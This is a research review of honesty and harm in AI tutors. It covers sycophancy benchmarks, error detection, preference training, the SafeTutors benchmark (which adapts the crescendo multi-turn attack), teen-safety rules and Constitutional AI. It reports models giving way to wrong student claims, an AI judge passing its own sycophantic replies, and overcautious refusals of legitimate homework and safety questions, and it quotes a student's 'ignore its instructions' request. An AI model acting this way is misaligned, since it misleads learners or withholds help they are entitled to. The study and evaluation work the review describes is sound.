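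Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that sycophancy is a particular problem for tutors, because correcting a misconception often causes friction that preference training discourages. They point to OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025 as a sign that the problem reaches real products. It is less clear how much sycophancy comes from preference training, and Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, notes that researchers still debate the mechanism. A model could also learn deference from ordinary text, in which people who suggest an answer are often right.

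Ratings can also favour a tutor for qualities unrelated to truth. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) includes a comparison on only 30 examples, in which GPT-4o did well on qualities such as empathy and scaffolding, but at the expense of correctness. One of GPT-4o's conversations ended in gibberish.

### How often models give way to students

Arvin tested whether a student's guess changes a model's answer. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects. In the control version, the student asked for the right answer. In the others, she suggested one option ("Is it C?") or said she was choosing between two. Her suggestions were sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

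The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right in the control version. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when she mentioned only wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by about 8 points in total. GPT-4.1 was newer and generally more capable than GPT-4o, but students' suggestions affected it more.

When models changed their answers, they usually switched to an answer the student had mentioned. GPT-4o did this on 4% of questions and GPT-4.1-nano on 19%, while switches to any other answer stayed below 3% for every model. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave a wrong option a probability of 21% in the control version and 99% after the student asked whether that option was correct.

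A student who asks a tutor to check her work needs a verdict that doesn't depend on her guess. Otherwise the tutor is most accurate for students who already know the answer, which Arvin sees as a threat to educational equity. Some deference might be reasonable when a model can't decide between B and C, because a student who asks "Is it C?" usually has some reason for thinking so. The models in this test had to reply with a single letter and had no instructions to teach, so a tutor that works through the problem first may do better.

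Kasneci and Kasneci looked at what happens when a student argues. In their EduFrameTrap benchmark, a student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. Only the last reply counts. The benchmark has 360 misconceptions across six subjects, and each comes with three levels of student confidence and three kinds of pressure. For the bracket problem, the pressure might look like this:

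- **Authority:** "My notes say that 3(x+2) is 3x+2."
- **A plea for reassurance:** "Please don't tell me I'm wrong again."
- **An advanced context:** "It works in arithmetic modulo 4."

The last claim is true. Arithmetic modulo 4 wraps round after 4 as a clock does after 12, so 6 and 2 count as the same number there. But the claim is irrelevant to her homework, and a tutor that accepts it leaves her with the wrong method.

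The table gives the share of final replies that accepted or seriously blurred the misconception, for two models released in late 2025.

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The totals are almost identical, but the weaknesses differ. In maths, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way 26% of the time when given an advanced context. The student's confidence usually made little difference. The clearest exception was again Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an advanced context, which gave way to 27% of tentative students but only 12% to 14% of more assertive ones.

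These rates depend heavily on the judge. Kasneci and Kasneci used the same two models as judges, and they disagreed about 530 of the 4,529 replies. The researchers read all 530 and classed 520 as sycophantic. As a judge, GPT-5.2 had flagged none of its own replies. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and overruled the judges on 10. If the other replies that both judges passed are similar, the true rate is above 20%. This matters for Constitutional AI because a feedback model that can't tell kindly correcting a student's mistake from accepting it will train the tutor to accept mistakes.

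One objection is that some of this deference is good teaching. A tutor should follow a teacher's notation, and harsh correction can discourage a learner. Kasneci and Kasneci accept both points and count a reply as a failure only if it gives up a correction the student needs. Telling tact from failure still takes judgement, and the researchers decided the disputed cases themselves. They also used language models to write the misconceptions and did not test whether students came away believing them.

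### Finding the student's mistake

A tutor that never gives in to a student's pushback can still misjudge the student's work. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of teacher-configured chatbots, separates a "missed error" from a "false error". Answering "Exactly right" to 7×8=54 is a missed error, while rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the model answer is a false error. A tutor can reduce either kind by making more of the other, so its detection rate means little without its rate of false errors.

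In 2024, Nico Daheim and colleagues had teachers mark the first wrong step in about a thousand student solutions, and found that the models of the time struggled to locate it. Newer models do much better. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) tested tutors' replies to correct and incorrect maths solutions, using GPT-5 and a small model trained for the purpose as graders. GPT-5 was also one of the tutors tested. Among its factually correct replies, 94% identified the mistake by its own grading and 85% by the small model's. Fewer showed where the mistake was, at 81% and 66% respectively.

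A tutor can ask good-sounding questions without finding the student's mistake. SocraticLM, an earlier model trained on dialogues full of guiding questions, clearly identified the mistake in only about 5% of its factually correct replies. It often asked general questions about the task, which avoid factual errors because they make no specific claims.

Tutoring models can also report errors that students didn't make, a problem that gets less attention. When Kakarla and colleagues had GPT-4 review 50 real tutoring dialogues, it tended to report student errors that human reviewers didn't find, sometimes only because the student had sounded unsure. A student who is told that a correct step is wrong may abandon a method that works.

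The graders are unreliable. Petukhova and colleagues cite a 2025 competition to predict how people would rate tutors' replies to mistakes. The best systems scored between 0.58 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect, depending on which quality of the reply they were predicting.

### How often tutors are wrong, and who notices

In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), people played students and asked five ChatGPT models for help with college algebra. The models were supposed to guide them without giving the answer. Each model tutored them on 30 problems, for a total of 150 dialogues.

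The tutors reached the right final answer in 89% of dialogues, and reviewers rated 90% as high-quality teaching. But only 57% of dialogues were correct throughout, and the figure for the best model, GPT-4o, was 75%. In six dialogues, the tutor made mistakes before reaching the correct final answer, which a test of final answers would have missed. In four, the tutor reached a wrong conclusion and refused to accept the student's correct answer.

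These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer tutors can be far more accurate. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors in a UK classroom trial found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafted messages, or 0.1%. Part of the gap arises because one study counted dialogues and the other counted messages. If a dialogue had ten tutor messages and errors occurred independently, a 43% chance of at least one error would mean that about 5.5% of messages were wrong, which is still far above the UK figure.

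Even a low error rate matters because students mostly don't notice the errors. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared learners whose chatbot made factual errors with learners whose chatbot didn't. Participants could consult reading materials and the internet. According to Stevens News, the university's own outlet, they also had an incentive to report errors but had only about a 15% chance of doing so. Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for the others. The study was a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups may explain part of this very large gap.

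Students' own reports are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students rated 82% of 962 AI outputs as perfect and only five as major errors. The outputs may have been that good, or novices may be unable to tell. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), an earlier study of an assistant for lecture videos, experts judged 97.6% of the answers factually correct, and users never pointed out the errors in the rest.

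*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on statistics exams, describes a model that marked 0.30€ wrong when the expected answer was 30 cents. Most students would notice that mistake. The more serious errors were well-written but wrong or incomplete explanations of a concept, because a student still learning the concept has nothing to check them against.

### Admitting doubts and mistakes

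If students can't spot errors, the tutor has to help them, and the easiest way is a general warning. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, gave 252 school students one of two versions of a maths tutoring system, and those who saw a warning about possible mistakes asked for more hints. The warning changed their behaviour, but asking a fallible tutor for more hints isn't the same as checking what it says. *Interacting with fallible AI* tested a stronger instruction outside tutoring, telling people to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. This instruction helped in only one of four experiments.

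Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A likely reason is that constant hedging doesn't show students which replies to check. If a tutor hedges ten replies and only one is wrong, a student may stop using the nine good ones too. Calibration in Askell and colleagues' sense would mean hedging the replies most likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues also found that learners detected errors of logic more easily when the chatbot was less wordy.

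*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that these assistants generally fix an error only after the student raises it. Students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) described chatbots that, when challenged, either repeated the error or apologised and changed the answer, and they couldn't tell from an apology whether the new answer was right. A sycophantic tutor apologises just as readily when the student is wrong. An admission is more useful when it names the error and gives the student a way to check the correction, as in "I said that 3 times 2 is 5, but it's 6. Try x=1 in both expressions and see whether they match."

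Most of the evidence on how this affects trust comes from outside tutoring. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a paper on social chatbots, cites research in which people considered agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites 2003 experiments in which people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it make a mistake, but trusted and relied on it more once they knew why it made such mistakes. AI tutors may start at a disadvantage, because people tend to react more harshly to errors by AI than by humans, according to research reviewed in *AI expectation violations and learner engagement in EFL contexts*.

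An explanation does harm, though, if it leads students to rely more on a tutor that is still often wrong. Some loss of trust can be healthy. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) describes a course that deliberately used weaker models, in which many students accepted fluent replies at first and grew more careful after seeing errors.

### Training tutors to handle mistakes honestly

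Petukhova and colleagues trained models to respond better to incorrect work. They began with supervised fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues, including some new ones that used maths solutions written by language models as the students' work. They then used DPO.

To make the preference pairs, they had GPT-5 write a good reply to each of 5,878 wrong solutions. GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions, each of which damaged one quality:

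- **Factuality:** the reply is correct and doesn't misrepresent what the student wrote.
- **Mistake identification:** the reply shows, directly or indirectly, that something is wrong. "Nice try" fails.
- **Targetedness:** the reply addresses the student's main misunderstanding.
- **Revealing the answer:** the reply may give the result of a small step but not the final answer.
- **Clarity:** the wording isn't awkward or confusing.

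This produced 29,390 pairs. The first three qualities closely match judging the work correctly and stating that judgment clearly. The researchers gave the clarity pairs half weight because many of the supposedly unclear replies were harmless paraphrases.

The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-5 graded as factually correct. The tuned models also received the correct solution and a note on whether the student was right.

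| Tutor | When the student was wrong | When the student was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 2 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 40 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, then DPO | 43 | 76 |
| The same with 20,000 extra pairs | 57 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 76 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned, then DPO | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 97 | 95 |

Most of the improvement in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, came from fine-tuning. DPO added little at first. The researchers then noticed that the model often miscopied numbers from the problem or the student's work, so they made 20,000 more pairs in which the worse reply contained an altered number. Accuracy rose by about ten points overall, but more than four in ten of the model's replies to incorrect student work still contained a factual error.

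GPT-4.1-nano got worse after DPO, especially when the student was right. The two Qwen models given only the dialogue, without the correct solution or the note, also made more factual errors after DPO when the student was right, but not when the student was wrong. This may be because every preference pair started from a wrong solution, so DPO included no examples of good replies to correct work. The fine-tuning data did include correct solutions, which the researchers had added so that the model wouldn't treat every solution as wrong. An obvious next test would be to add preference pairs for correct work.

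Ten people, mostly students and professors of language technology, also compared replies. They preferred the final Qwen model to GPT-5 in 54% of 35 comparisons, too small a sample to show which model people prefer. They could see the correct solution, and they most often rejected GPT-5's replies for revealing the final answer. Qwen did slightly better here despite making far more factual errors in the larger test, which again shows that a preference can combine honesty with other qualities.

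The training also leaves out pressure from the student. Each preference pair responds to a single solution, and the student never argues, cites her notes or asks the tutor not to say she is wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci want developers to train for those situations. For the bracket problem, a preference pair might respond to "My notes say 3x+2", with "Let's test your notes with x=1" as the better reply and "Your notes are right, sorry for the confusion" as the worse one.

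## Harmlessness: what counts as harm to a learner

A student who copies the full solution to 3(x+2)=15 (reply A) misses practice she needed, but a safety check that looks for abuse or weapons instructions won't flag the reply.

A tutor can do three kinds of harm. Harmful content is material that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as bomb instructions, or unsuitable for a child, such as pornography. Harm to wellbeing comes from how the tutor treats a child, even if each message looks fine alone. A tutor might encourage a lonely 13-year-old to confide only in it, or carry on with a maths exercise after a child writes that she doesn't want to be alive. Pedagogical harm is damage to learning, as when a tutor reinforces a misconception, does the student's thinking for her or makes her depend on its help. One reply can do more than one kind of harm, as when a tutor tells a boy that he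 is "just not a maths person", which hurts him and gives him a reason to stop trying.

General safety training, including the original Constitutional AI, mostly targets harmful content, as do widely used tests. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), which is about training models rather than students, describes two of these tests. AdvBench has 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as threats, discrimination and cybercrime, and HEx-PHI has 330 in 11 prohibited categories. A tutor that did every student's homework could pass both. Training for accuracy doesn't prevent this either, since Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a model trained to be correct will usually just give the full answer.

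Whether something counts as harm also depends on what it is compared with. The unguarded chatbot in the Turkish trial left students worse off than a textbook did. A tutor that explains brackets well but never sets a harder problem merely helps less than it could. Askell and colleagues distinguished causing harm from withholding a benefit. This distinction is also practical in tutoring, because if every missed chance to teach counted as harm, training a model to put harmlessness first would do little to encourage it to explain anything.

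### The SafeTutors benchmark

In *SafeTutors*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) try to measure pedagogical harm in maths, physics and chemistry. In one of their examples, a student has to solve 3x+5=20 and asks whether x=2. A safe tutor gets her to substitute 2 and check, while an unsafe tutor tells her that x=5 and shows the working, which is correct and clear but leaves her nothing to do.

The benchmark has 11 categories of harm, divided into 48 narrower risks. The table gives an example of each category and, for two of the models, the percentage of maths replies that counted as harmful. The first number is for single questions and the second for whole conversations.

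| Category | What the tutor might do | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Do the student's thinking for her | 75 → 88 | 50 → 92 |
| Epistemic | Expect her to accept claims without reasons or sources | 55 → 24 | 36 → 31 |
| Metacognitive | Check her work so that she never learns to check it | 77 → 94 | 66 → 96 |
| Motivational | Make shortcuts tempting or dull her curiosity | 90 → 60 | 34 → 94 |
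| Developmental and equity | Pitch an explanation too high or too low, or show cultural bias | 16 → 65 | 20 → 80 |
| Instructional | Drift away from the goal of the lesson | 92 → 63 | 21 → 80 |
| Behavioural | Complete an assignment for her | 81 → 92 | 50 → 90 |
| Integrity | Blur who did the work | 74 → 83 | 21 → 87 |
| Informational | Give false or misleading information | 14 → 6 | 12 → 6 |
| Reflective | Never challenge her ideas or ask her to compare them | 80 → 86 | 47 → 92 |
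| Pedagogical relationship | Encourage blind trust, dependence or emotional attachment | 17 → 84 | 14 → 88 |

To build the test, the researchers took about 500 problems per subject from existing datasets and reworked them to invite a particular harm. For the single questions, they added a request, such as one for the answer or a shortcut. For the conversations, they adapted crescendo, a method of attacking chatbots that starts innocently and escalates. A student might ask for help with 3(x+2)=15, then ask the tutor to write the next line, and finally to do the whole worksheet. They used GPT-5.2 to filter out examples that didn't invite harm, which left 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns.

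People then checked samples of both. Undergraduates mostly agreed on whether the science was sound and the student's request realistic (Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether each example fitted its category, and agreed less (0.74). Crowdworkers agreed least (0.69).

Hazra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Phi, Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Yi families, along with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The open-weight models date from 2023 and 2024, so current tutors may do better. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5) assessed each reply by majority vote. As a check, two doctoral students labelled 900 single replies and 300 conversations, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.76.

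Harm rates for the open-weight models were often between 60% and 93% on single questions. Larger models weren't reliably less harmful. Qwen2.5-72B had a lower rate than the 7-billion-parameter version in 17 of the 33 combinations of subject and category, and a higher one in 14. The paper claims that every model exceeded 60% in at least five categories, but in its own figures GPT-5-mini did so in only one to three, depending on the subject.

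The paper's best-known result is that "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% on single questions to 77.8% in conversations, but this covers only the pedagogical relationship category. Across all categories, the paper's reported averages rose by 6 to 11 percentage points. GPT-5-mini did much worse, with a simple average of its 11 categories rising from about 34% to about 75% in each subject. A developer who tested it only on single questions would have badly misjudged it.

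Hazra and colleagues conclude that longer dialogue makes tutors more harmful. The test can't establish this, because the conversations used different examples and the student pushed harder as the dialogue went on. A fairer comparison would include equally long conversations in which the student doesn't push. The rates also don't show how often tutors harm students in ordinary use, since the researchers kept only examples that invited a failure.

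The scoring also mixes harm with missed benefits. On single questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave away the answer in 37.9% of its chemistry replies, the highest share the paper reports, yet many more of its replies counted as harmful in most categories. Some of those replies may have been explanations that didn't challenge the student, since almost no model challenged students. A clear explanation may be the right help for a beginner. No real students took part, so the benchmark can't show which of these replies damaged learning.

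### Rules for younger users

SafeTutors doesn't set out to test sexual content or self-harm, which are central to the rules that developers write for minors. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and one of its aims is to prevent serious harm to users. In December 2025, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), they rest on four commitments:

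- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults.
- Set clear expectations.

The model should take extra care with self-harm, sexualised roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If a teenager is in immediate danger, it should urge them to contact emergency services. OpenAI was then facing several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicide and psychosis, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*.

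The rules became stricter in August 2026, with a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users get this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the company's system estimates that they are under 18. The model should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A tutor that says "I missed you yesterday!" to bring a student back to her algebra would break at least the last rule.

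The version for teenagers also addresses pedagogical harm. When a student seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a reminder can direct them to study mode, and parents can set hours when study mode is on by default. These are product features, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often the reminder detects a shortcut or interrupts a legitimate question.

Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18 or over, but children can still reach Claude through other companies' products. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should adapt its replies when there are signs that a user is a minor, but should not guess someone's age from weak evidence. Google allows teenagers to use its Gemini app, and in 2025 it began opening the app to children under 13 through parent-managed accounts.

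A school tutor built on one of these models doesn't necessarily have the protections in the developer's own app. OpenAI offers teen safety policies that outside developers can use, but the tutoring company has to adopt them. Schools usually know how old their pupils are, which gives the tutor an advantage over a general chatbot.

Safety tests for children mostly cover content. OpenAI has begun to include under-18 tests in the reports it publishes with its models, which cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. MinorBench, which Shaun Khoo and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether models refuse unsuitable questions from children. Results varied widely across the six models they tested.

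### When caution does harm

XSTest, a 2023 benchmark by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tests for the opposite fault, refusing safe requests. It includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Llama 2, a model released that year, refused many of them. Many questions in school subjects also sound unsafe but are safe.

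A 15-year-old writing about the Rwandan genocide might ask how radio broadcasts persuaded people to kill their neighbours. A good answer has to say that broadcasters called Tutsi people cockroaches, which may cause a hate speech filter to block the answer. She may then search the web and find pages that deny the genocide. The tutor can leave out gruesome details that don't help her understand. If she asks for a new broadcast in the same style, the tutor can offer to analyse a real one with her, which teaches her more and doesn't add to the propaganda.

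A 14-year-old might ask whether someone can get pregnant the first time they have sex. The answer is yes, and a student who isn't told may act on the opposite belief. OpenAI's cautions about sexualised roleplay and explicit content don't mention plain facts about pregnancy, but a model trained to be careful about sex and minors may refuse to answer anyway. Parents and schools disagree about what to teach at which age, so a school may have reasons to limit what the tutor says. If it does, the tutor should at least suggest someone the student can ask, such as a school nurse. If the question suggests that someone is pressuring the student, the priority is getting them help from an adult they trust.

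A chemistry student who asks why she mustn't mix bleach with an acidic cleaner needs to know that the mixture gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas. A tutor that refuses to answer because the question involves poisonous gas withholds the safety warning. A request for instructions for producing the gas in quantity is different, because she doesn't need them to stay safe or to understand the reaction.

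A cautious filter can block far more legitimate questions than harmful ones. As an invented example, suppose 10 of every 10,000 chemistry questions come from students who mean harm, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It stops 9 harmful questions and about 500 legitimate ones, or roughly 55 for each harmful one. That trade-off could be acceptable for questions about nerve agents, where one success might kill many people, but not for questions already answered by the warning label on a bottle.

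Refusing to help with homework (reply D) prevents even less harm, since the student wanted help with a bracket, and it may send her to a chatbot without safeguards. Racquel Gibson, a Miami maths teacher whom OpenAI quotes, points out that not every student has someone at home who can help. A refusal harms those students the most. SafeTutors can't measure this harm properly, because it has no ordinary questions on which a tutor could be too cautious.

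### Graded work

Now suppose 3(x+2)=15 is on a graded take-home test, and the teacher has banned outside help. People disagree about who is harmed if the tutor solves it for the student.

One view is that a student who cheats harms other people. Her classmates may lose a place or a prize to someone who didn't do the work, and her teacher will think she understands brackets and move on. Later, a college may rely on a grade that poorly reflects what she can do. Her consent doesn't settle the matter on this view, because she can't consent on her classmates' behalf. A tutor that knowingly helps her takes part in a deception, even if its algebra is correct.

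The opposing view is that the main loss is the student's own practice, and that enforcing the rules is the school's job. A chatbot usually has no access to those rules. Some teachers ban AI while others allow it for checking answers, and a question from a test looks the same as one from a textbook. A tutor that treats every worksheet as a possible test will accuse honest students and refuse help they are entitled to. Determined cheats will use another chatbot. If that makes a take-home test unreliable, the school may need to change it, for example by asking students to explain their work in class.

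Hazra and colleagues' integrity category counts as harm both a student's loss of ownership of her learning and misrepresentation of what she understands. Grouping them together makes sense in a broad list of risks, but they call for different responses. If the only concern is her learning, the tutor might reasonably give a full solution after she has made an honest attempt, but on a test even a good hint can be unfair to her classmates.

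The objection about unknown rules is strong for a general chatbot but much weaker for a tutor that a school runs. Pisan's tutor gives almost no help during exams held in its own system, so it doesn't have to guess whether a student is cheating. A general chatbot has less information. If it suspects that a student wants a shortcut, steering her towards guided help, as OpenAI does for teenagers, is better than accusing her or flatly refusing. But if her teacher has banned all help, even the bracket question (reply B) breaks the rule, however good it is for her algebra. When she says that the work is a test, the tutor should ask what help her teacher allows. If the answer is none, it should offer to go over brackets with her after she has handed in the test.

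## Written principles: what a tutor's constitution contains and how it is applied

Someone has to write down rules such as "hint before explaining" or "ask what help the teacher allows" before a developer can train a tutor to follow them. For Constitutional AI, a language model must also be able to test a reply against the rules. "Be a good teacher" is a poor test because it leaves nearly the whole decision to the model.

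### From a principle to a training signal

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, describe three versions of each rule. An item is the rule in its author's own words. A statement rewrites it as something the assistant should do, and a principle turns it into an instruction for choosing between two responses. For a tutor, the three might look like this:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
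| Item | Good tutors guide before they tell. |
| Statement | The assistant should guide the student towards the next step before showing it to her. |
| Principle | Choose the response that guides the student towards the next step without doing it for her. |

The critique and revision stage works on one reply at a time. Suppose the model gives the student the full solution to 3(x+2)=15 (reply A). The developer's prompts then tell it to criticise and rewrite that reply:

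| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| First reply | 3x+6=15, so 3x=9 and x=3. |
| Request for a critique | Identify any step in the reply that the student could do herself. |
| Critique | She solved 3x+2=15 correctly, so she knows how to isolate x. Her only mistake was in the bracket. The reply fixes that mistake for her and then does two steps she can already do. |
| Request for a revision | Rewrite the reply so that it guides her to the mistake without correcting it. |
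| Revision | You solved your equation correctly, but look at the bracket again. What does the 3 multiply? |

The developer fine-tunes a model on the student's message paired with the revision, so that it learns to give the revised reply straight away. This helps only if the revision is better than the original. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the condition as

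$$R(f_{\text{rev}}(y)) > R(y)$$

where y is the first reply, f_rev(y) is the revision and R measures how well a reply fits the principles. A revision such as "The 3 multiplies both terms, so what is 3 times 2?" still leaks the key step, so it barely improves on the full solution. A revision can also fit the principle better and still teach worse, as when a beginner who needs a worked example gets a question instead.

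The survey also warns that a model can learn to repeat the language of its principles without grasping their meaning. A tutor with this fault might end every reply with "What do you think?", whatever the student had written.

In the ranking stage, the multiple-choice question would contain the student's message and the principle about guiding, with the full solution as option A and the bracket question as option B. (Each question uses one principle drawn at random, as *Institutional AI* (2026) explains.) The feedback model gives each option a log probability, ℓ, and the share for B becomes

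$$p_B = \frac{e^{\ell_B}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}}$$

If the log probabilities are −1.9 for A (the full solution) and −0.5 for B (the bracket question), the label is about 20% for A and 80% for B. Training on that label pushes the reward model to score the bracket question above the full solution by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A reward model that had scored the full solution higher by 1 would reverse its ranking.

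Drawing principles at random can hide a conflict between them. Suppose half of the comparisons use the principle about guiding, and the bracket question gets a label of 90%. The other half use "Choose the response that answers the student's question most directly", and the bracket question gets 20%. The labels average 55%, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.2. The developer has trained a tutor with almost no preference between hinting and telling, and may never have discussed which it should do.

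### What existing texts say about learners

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wrote its main document for tutors, but both cover people who may want to learn. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution explains the company's reasons at length, which Anthropic expects will make training more likely to produce good values.

The passage closest to tutoring is about reliance. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

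The student with the bracket problem hasn't said that she wants to learn algebra, but 3(x+2)=15 looks like a school exercise, and few people need the answer to one for its own sake. The constitution also distinguishes a person's immediate desires from their final goals. Her immediate desire might be to get x=3, and her final goal to pass algebra. But Claude is not supposed to assume too much about what people "really" want. The constitution doesn't settle whether Claude should give her the full solution or the bracket question, and either would be reasonable.

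That openness is deliberate, because Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules, which can't anticipate every case. It also worries that training on a narrow rule can change a model's character. If Claude were trained to always recommend professional help for emotional topics, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than meeting people's needs. A rule such as "Never give a student the answer" could have a similar effect on a tutor, although Anthropic doesn't discuss that case.

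But Anthropic also lists situations that favour rules, including those where flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. A student with homework due in ten minutes has such a reason. A fixed rule therefore makes more sense for a school test, where one persuasive message could defeat the test's purpose, than for practice, where the right amount of help depends on the student.

OpenAI's Model Spec has included a tutoring example since its first draft, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). In it, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade student and to give hints without the answer or full solution. The problem is to find the dimensions of a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. The student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem step by step.

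The approved reply offers to work through the problem together, helps the student by telling her that the next step is to turn the description into an equation, and asks whether she knows how to do that. The rejected reply starts to set up the equation for her. The example was still in the October 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to it in the two revisions since.

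The example is about authority more than teaching. The student gets a hint because the developer's instructions take priority over hers, and the model would follow an instruction to give every answer immediately for the same reason. When the developer gives no instructions, OpenAI allows the model to pursue only the goals that its other instructions entail. The model may consider the user's long-term goals and politely push back against a request that seems to go against her interests, but it should respect her final decision. A student in an ordinary chat who insists on the answer, x=3, should therefore probably get it.

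OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this deference on the grounds that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. Anthropic gives its model more room to decide what serves a person's interests. This could help a student who doesn't know what she needs, but it makes the model's behavior harder to predict.

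Google's LearnLM work is more specific about teaching. It draws on five principles from learning science, which the table applies to the bracket problem.

| LearnLM principle | What a tutor might do |
|---|---|
| Inspire active learning | Let her expand the bracket herself |
| Manage cognitive load | Deal with the bracket first and leave the rest of the equation alone |
| Adapt to the learner | Show a worked example if she has never seen a bracket expanded |
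| Stimulate curiosity | Ask whether any x could make 3(x+2) equal to 3x+2 |
| Deepen metacognition (awareness of one's own learning) | Ask how she could have tested 13/3 before handing it in |

These principles can conflict. Asking a question encourages active learning, but giving a beginner an example may better manage cognitive load, because the beginner doesn't have to search for the method. A judge given only the list has no basis for deciding which principle should take priority, so a constitution for tutors also needs to explain when each one applies.

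*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes principles that value "productive friction". Under them, a model would correct misunderstandings even when the user resists, and encourage people to try solving problems themselves before giving them solutions. The paper argues that earlier constitutions mainly reduce friction, for example by favouring the reply that a courteous and friendly person would give. This criticism fits some of the original principles, but it fits Anthropic's 2026 text less well, because that text warns against sycophancy and against serving short-term interests at long-term cost. Friction also needs a limit, since a tutor could create it just by refusing all help.

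Publishing a principle doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do, and both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their models don't always behave as their documents describe.

### An attempt at a constitution for teaching

The most direct attempt to write such principles for education is *Educational CAI*, Puranam's final project for a 2024 course on AI alignment. It proposes 25 principles for an AI that teaches 10- to 19-year-olds.

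Puranam began with theories of learning. These included cognitive load theory, which holds that teaching should respect the limits of working memory, and self-determination theory, which traces motivation to people's need for choice, competence and connection. Puranam then added ethical guidance from UNESCO and from the American and British education departments. From these sources, Puranam extracted desirable traits, wrote them up as "Choose the response which" statements and simplified them. The final versions all begin with "I will" and include promises to develop critical thinking and to encourage regular self-reflection.

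Puranam planned to train a model on the principles but lacked the expertise and resources, so he instead put all 25 into a system prompt for Claude and compared its replies with those it gave without the prompt. The replies were similar in many cases, but the prompted ones were longer, explained more and often referred to the principles. Referring to the principles is a doubtful improvement, because a student gains little from being told that an explanation promotes self-directed learning.

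Claude then graded the prompted replies from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the principles, and the average was above 4. This is weak evidence that the principles work. The grading prompt described the replies as coming from a model following those principles, which may have encouraged high marks. Puranam reported no grades for the unprompted replies, so the 25 principles may have added nothing to the score. Claude also gave each reply a single overall grade, so the grades don't show which principles a reply followed. Puranam also planned a public survey, but the write-up has no results from it.

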